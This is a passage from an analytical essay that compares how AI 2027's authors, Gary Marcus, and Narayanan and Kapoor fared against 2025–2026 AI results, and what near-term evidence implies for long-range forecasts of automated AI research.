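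ARC Prize treats the standard score as the like-for-like figure, so it is the one to use for comparing models. The higher score still shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's software. The 37-point gap between the two scores supports Marcus's view that the surrounding software matters a great deal. But the gap can't account for most of the progress, since the best score had been about 0.5% in March and Astra reached 62.7% without OpenAI's special features.

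The result is compatible with AI 2027, whose Agent-1 still fails at unfamiliar games in early 2026, and with Lunt's forecast of this kind of progress. Marcus had cited GPT-5's poor score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, as evidence that the model was nothing special. To be consistent, he should count the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 in Astra's favour.

### How AI 2027's authors changed their yardsticks

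Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also explained away some misses. GPT-5 fell well short of the time-horizon curve they had published with the scenario. One of them said the curve was a simplified version of the group's model. He apologised and accepted that readers could reasonably judge the group by the curve, but argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model.

The full model dates from April 2025, so the authors did not invent it to excuse the miss. But it produces many possible curves, and the authors compared events with a central one among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does. This curve is a natural choice, but they used it after the published one had failed, and it raised the calculated pace from 0.66 to 1.04.

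The replacement curve makes a testable prediction. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project said that the curve puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR and Naam put Mythos, which METR evaluated in March, at three to four hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would therefore take about five doublings in nine months, while the recent pace would give two or three. The curve gets steeper over time, so being on schedule in February was easier than staying on schedule will be. A version of the group's newer model that runs at the scenario's speed reaches a horizon of about a working year by the same date, some 17 times as long.

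The authors' decision to lower their estimate of early-2025 uplift is easier to defend, because it made their own forecast look worse. It meant that by the end of 2025 AI had only reached the uplift they had assumed for the start of the year. METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced programmers was also one of Lifland's reasons for expecting AGI later, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

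But a lower starting point can help the authors later. Since August they have relied most on a method that extrapolates uplift minus one, the part of the speed due to AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that uplift has now reached 2. If it started at 1.3, the extra speed rose from 0.3 to 1, which is 1.7 doublings. If it started at 1.1, the extra speed rose from 0.1 to 1, which is 3.3 doublings in the same time. The lower starting estimate would therefore imply faster growth and earlier forecast dates, so the authors should publish forecasts with both starting points.

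They also said in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown, which they had not made clear before. The condition is reasonable, and they announced it well before most of their dates, but if an automated coder comes late, they could use it to blame governments or the pauses at AI companies. A fair score would require them to say in advance how much delay a given pause should cause.

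### One case from each side

Marcus's explanation that symbolic tools produced much of the recent progress only partly passes the test. He wrote in 2022 that trustworthy AI would need explicit tools for reasoning and planning, so he did not make up the idea after Mythos. But he did not say how much tool use would turn a language model into the kind of system he recommends. If a code interpreter is enough, he can count almost any success by a modern agent as support for his view.

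He has also applied the idea unevenly. ChatGPT could already run code and search the web when GPT-5 came out, yet Marcus counted GPT-5's failures against language models. When Mythos did well, he gave much of the credit to the tools. The Olympiad result is also hard to explain this way, because OpenAI said its gold-medal model worked without tools. Marcus and Davis suspected that the model was "not simply a standard LLM", which may be right, but nobody outside the company could check. Marcus could make the explanation much stronger by naming a task that no language model will manage without tools, however large it is.

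The comparable case for AI 2027 is Kokotajlo's change to the 80% time horizon required in his forecast for an automated coder. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, he cut this requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, the cut brings the milestone forward by about six months, roughly a third of the change in his median that quarter.

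He had published the three-year figure, but apparently no rule for when an impressive model should lower it. He may also have counted the same evidence twice, because Opus 4.6's long time horizon had already led him to expect faster growth, and its general impressiveness then led him to lower the figure. The change is legitimate if he meant that Opus 4.6 was more useful than he would have expected from a model with a 12-hour horizon, but the group did not make this clear in its short explanation.

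Kokotajlo's new figure can be proved wrong. If a model reaches an 80% horizon of one year and companies still prefer to keep their human engineers, he was wrong to lower it. But METR can't yet measure horizons close to a year, and his group now gives more weight to uplift, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. He would pass the test more convincingly if he also raised the requirement after a model with a long horizon turned out to be less useful than expected.

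Both men had put part of their explanation on record but left out the part that would have constrained them. Kokotajlo did better at specifying which results his explanation rules out, because he gave a number.

### People who changed their minds

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote after the 2025 Olympiad that AI was obviously not about to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He named several likely obstacles, including long-term planning and unclear rewards, but said some might soon disappear. Ten months later, he called the unit distance result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped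 humans*, 2026). Litt had said beforehand that research was what mattered, and he changed his assessment when AI produced some.

After GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, became less confident in both an early explosion and an early plateau. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that he saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. But time horizons on software tasks were on trend or somewhat above it, which he took as evidence against the view that progress had begun to level off shortly after GPT-4. Kokotajlo largely agreed and moved his own median later that month.

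By the spring of 2026, Ball thought many influential Americans had sincerely given up the idea that AI was hitting a wall, though he said it was still common in academia and in many governments outside the leading AI powers. He predicted that "the view will return" if another release could plausibly look like evidence of a wall.

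## Whether near-term records should change trust in long-range claims

If Ball is right, the next disappointing release will change many people's minds about the coming decade. After GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor questioned how good anyone's evidence could have been if one product could overturn it. Near-term results are still relevant, since they are the only results anyone has. How much a result should change trust in a long-range claim depends on how strongly it favours one view over the other, and on how much the claim depends on which view is right.

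### From a result to a long-range claim

The probabilities in this example are invented. The fast view is that AI will soon automate its own research, and the slow view is that change will be gradual, over decades. A reader starts with 20% on the fast view and 80% on the slow one, which is odds of 1 to 4.

Learning that agents were unreliable in 2025 would hardly change the probability of the fast view. If unreliable agents were 90% likely under the fast view and 98% likely under the slow view, that probability would fall only from about 20% to about 19%.

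Suppose the same reader, starting again with a 20% probability for the fast view, learns that AI laboratories' revenue grew fivefold in a year. This had a 40% chance under the fast view and a 10% chance under the slow view. The odds in favor of the fast view therefore rise by a factor of four, from 1:4 to 1:1, and the reader's probability for it rises to 50%.

The next step is to apply this to a long-range claim, such as superintelligence within ten years. Say the claim has a 50% chance if the fast view is right and a 5% chance if the slow view is right. The reader's probability for the claim was

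0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%,

and after the news about revenue it is

0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 27.5%.

Confidence in the fast view rose by 30 percentage points, but confidence in the claim rose by less than 15. Even a reader who became certain of the fast view would be only 50% confident in the claim, because someone can hold that view and still doubt the claim.

The combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew by a factor of about 4.8 in 2025, but nobody had written down beforehand how likely fivefold growth was under each view. If the chance under the slow view were 25% instead of 10%, the reader would end up with a probability of 29% for the fast view and 18% for the claim. The size of the update therefore depends heavily on the chance of fivefold growth under the slow view, and Narayanan and Kapoor made no revenue forecast.

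The calculation also assumes that revenue affects the claim only by favouring one view over the other. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research a lot would bear on the claim more directly, because even someone who already holds the fast view should then expect superintelligence sooner.

### Why several successes can count as one

Repeating the multiplication for every success can overstate the evidence. Suppose the valuations of AI companies also rose sharply, and that this too had a 40% chance on the fast view and 10% on the slow one. Multiplying the two factors of four gives 16, which would raise the reader's probability for the fast view from 20% to 80%.

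But investors pay more for a company largely because its revenue is growing. The second factor has to take account of what the reader already knows:

ratio for A and B = [P(A | fast) ÷ P(A | slow)] × [P(B | A, fast) ÷ P(B | A, slow)].

Once revenue has grown fivefold, soaring valuations might be 95% likely on the fast view and 90% on the slow one. The second factor is 1.06, which raises the reader's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 51%. Treating related events as independent also made Marcus's eight long shots look so improbable.

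Benchmarks, time horizons, revenue and the share of code that AI writes all depend on the same few models, so a good year for those models will improve all four measures. The AI 2027 team may have given this too little weight in August 2026. When they extrapolated coding uplift, revenue and time horizons, all three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. In the AI Futures Project's update, Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had given "basically the same answer, independently", and he became slightly more confident. The team admits in a footnote that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, though most members avoided looking at the results first. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic surprised the team badly.

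Their November forecast also combines several methods. Lifland and colleagues tried to date a "superhuman AI researcher", the AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
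| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

All four rely on information from inside Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

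If AI caused about the same share of a 1.4-fold pace, its contribution would be roughly 1.3. The scenario implies about 1.45 for the end of 2026, so AI progress would be slightly behind schedule rather than five months ahead.

### What both camps expected until 2029

Many results from 2025 and 2026 have a likelihood ratio close to 1 because the two camps expected the same things. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

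Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until it represented their views. It appeared in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on these forecasts, among others:

- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. Until then, automating one part of AI research will leave some other part as the bottleneck, so research will speed up, but not dramatically.
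- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It might do the same on ARC-AGI-3.
- At the end of 2029, none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

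So GPT-6 Astra's good result on ARC-AGI-3 favoured neither side, and an agent that gets a hotel booking wrong in 2028 won't either.

Both camps can also make the same mistake, which gives no reason to trust one more than the other. Their shared forecast about new science already looks too cautious, at least if mathematics counts. Litt thought that AI had produced the unit distance result autonomously, almost three years before the date in the statement. In late November 2026, *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, though a proof with a human partner is not an independent discovery.

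The camps agreed about what was most likely but differed more about what was possible. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not come before 2029, since their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because AI would have to learn from real-world use, which limits how fast it can improve.

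The agreement lasted almost exactly a year, until Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 update gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The lower end of that range is compatible with thinking that strong AGI will probably come later, but the upper end is not.

### Reasons to let the record count

*Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by someone who works at OpenAI, criticises much of the alarm about AI that improves AI, but concedes that the people who are alarmed have got "an awful lot about AI right so far". Their record is a reasonable argument for listening to them, but a weaker one for believing their account of the 2030s, because many of their correct forecasts required only extending existing trends.

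Kokotajlo uses the record to adjust the scenario's dates. He treats the real world as following AI 2027's events at a different speed, so a pace of 65% moved the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August 2026 he added that a pace of 60% would put the automated coder in early 2028, compared with mid-2027 at 75%. Even a 15-point error in the grading would therefore move that date by only about seven months.

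This method is useful for someone who already accepts the story and wants to know when it will happen. It can't test the story, because dividing by a slower pace only delays the takeoff. It would give a date even if Narayanan were right about the long run. At a quarter of the scenario's speed, for example, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of the takeoff become 84, and the takeoff begins in 2032.

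It also applies a single speed to two different processes. Progress before the takeoff comes mainly from more computing power and human research, but during the takeoff AI speeds up AI research. Revenue at 90% of the predicted pace is weak evidence of how strong that feedback will be.

The authors have changed their own dates a lot in response to events. The table gives their median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of these dates come from the AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts. The April 2026 dates were calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that they announced that month.

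| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Revising timelines in both directions is reasonable, because forecasters who could predict that their next revision would be towards a later date should already have made it. The authors' willingness to lengthen their timelines in 2025, when critics were eager to quote the change, also counts in their favour.

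But not all the revisions were responses to AI progress. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly reflected corrections to the group's forecasting model, and his move to 2035 came from the early results of a new model. At the start of 2026, Lifland expected one milestone in 2035; by November, the group gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Any single date from the group is probably uncertain by several years, whether it last moved earlier or later.

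Near-term results have also changed long-range views for good reasons. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060. The next year he concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and moved his median to about 2050. Kokotajlo's median has moved much less. It has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 in every forecast the group lists from November 2020 to January 2026, a period running from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. That could mean he understood early where AI was heading, or that near-term evidence has little influence on him.

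### What the record has not tested

The two camps disagree most about what happens once AI can do most AI research, and how quickly the rest of the economy changes after that. Until autumn 2026, there was almost no independent evidence on the first question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some, but much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

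METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves and not their companies, who think spending on compute explains more of the acceleration than METR does. The two positions may be partly compatible, because besides training, a company needs compute to run experiments and the AI that helps its researchers.

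According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress hasn't otherwise changed. METR also found that people remain in control of the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, so AI is not yet designing its successors alone.

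In a note on Anthropic's chart of automated research, Narayanan explained why he doesn't think that delegating tasks to AI will result in an intelligence explosion. A researcher who delegates a task to AI hasn't automated it, because someone still has to check the work. Automating every task doesn't automate the whole process, an automated process may not produce faster progress, and faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

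His main evidence comes from software. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. He thinks many teams have basically reached that point, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people keeping the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

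The data on software releases support this argument. Its weakness is that the work between tasks may also shrink. Choosing the next experiment is one of the hardest parts of research to specify, and AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on problems whose answers a computer can check. Narayanan thinks AI might soon overcome its current limits in creativity and judgment, so he bases his argument on the process rather than on those limits.

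Benchmark scores can't settle this, and more of the same kind won't either, because people such as Lifland and Erdil disagree about what the scores mean. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say that superhuman performance on SWE-bench wouldn't mean AI could start replacing software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Larsen accept there is a gap between scores and useful work, but they think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and they treat the tests closest to AI research as important evidence.

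Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not act on probabilities of AI catastrophe. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they wrote that forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They argued that this leaves only personal judgment, whose accuracy nobody can check for an event that happens at most once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they recommend policies that help society adapt to whatever happens instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

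They are right that a good record on benchmark scores doesn't make someone's estimate of extinction risk reliable. But declining to give a number doesn't remove the need for judgment. A government that spends money on adapting to AI but none on preparing for a sudden takeoff is acting as if a takeoff were unlikely.

### How well people forecast the distant future

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran one of the few long-term tests of expert forecasts, described in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no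 advantage in the shorter forecasts.

This gives some reason to trust the long-range forecasts of people with good short-range records. However, Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose to study things that change slowly and rarely. AI 2027 predicts a sudden break from the past, and experience of ordinary years should help least in forecasting such a break.

Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, found very few forecasts of ten years or more that were precise enough to score and came with a stated confidence. The historical record therefore gives little reason to think anyone is good at long-range forecasting, though it doesn't show that the task is impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is consistent with this, since it found no relation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run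 risk.

Kokotajlo's own record goes back to 2021, when he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years. His critics Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about technology "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the second point in a discussion with one of them. Readers remember the essay partly because its technical predictions turned out so well, so it may make his record look slightly better than it is.

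AI 2027 has repeated the pattern, with its account of coding agents holding up much better than its forecasts that China would nationalise AI research and that the public would think about AI much more. A record should therefore affect trust mainly in claims of the same kind. Kokotajlo has earned some trust on whether AI will be able to do AI research by about 2030, but much less on how governments, companies and the public will react. The scenario's two endings depend on those reactions.

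### Results that would separate the views in 2027 and 2028

The joint statement ends by calling for measures that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives. Several already exist, since the AI 2027 team shortened its timelines in November.

| Result | AI 2027's authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, a company would choose AI over the world's best human researchers | Likely | Not expected; they think AI is nowhere close to improving itself |
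| Before 2028, AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% | Not expected for at least 50 years in many jobs |
| AI leads nearly all of Anthropic's research tasks | Research accelerates sharply | Research speeds up moderately, and people remain the bottleneck |
| AI reliably runs everyday errands on ordinary websites | Plausible by 2030, probable by 2035 | Much later |

The first row matters most because either outcome would be informative. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance, and the slow view gives 3%. A reader who starts with 50% confidence in the fast view should drop to 29% if no such AI exists at the end of 2027, and rise to 95% if one does. In April 2025, the authors' medians were 2028 or later. Judged by those forecasts, the absence of such an AI at the end of 2027 would have lowered confidence in their view much less.

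Two things could make this test unreliable. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but AI companies have already paused some of their work. The AI might also exist only inside a company that has reasons to hide it or exaggerate its abilities. Outside evaluators who are allowed to publish their evidence would help more than another benchmark.

The third row could give an earlier answer. Lifland and colleagues extend Anthropic's chart and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan, looking at the same chart, predicts that even fully automating tasks would bring no sudden change. Claude led 26% of research in August 2026. If that share passes 90%, someone should measure how fast the models are improving, including unreleased ones and those of other companies. Narayanan's view would be favoured if they were still improving at around twice the old pace, but he would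 find it very hard to explain five times the old pace.

The fourth row would be informative mainly if AI succeeds, since neither side would be very surprised if it still failed at errands in 2029. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. No assistant had clearly met that standard by December 2026. An assistant that met it in 2027 would miss his dates, but it would still be evidence against his reasons for expecting slow progress.

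Some predictions that sound like tests of AI 2027 are about other people's forecasts. Anthropic has predicted something like AGI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to be clearly refuted by mid-2027. It still expects AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and to succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. Passing 50% in early 2027 would therefore be consistent with a forecast that AGI will arrive later.

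The most useful result for 2028 may be a second year without anything close to a superhuman AI researcher. That would surprise even Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more cautious about 2027, if nobody slows down, while Narayanan and Kapoor would not be surprised at all.
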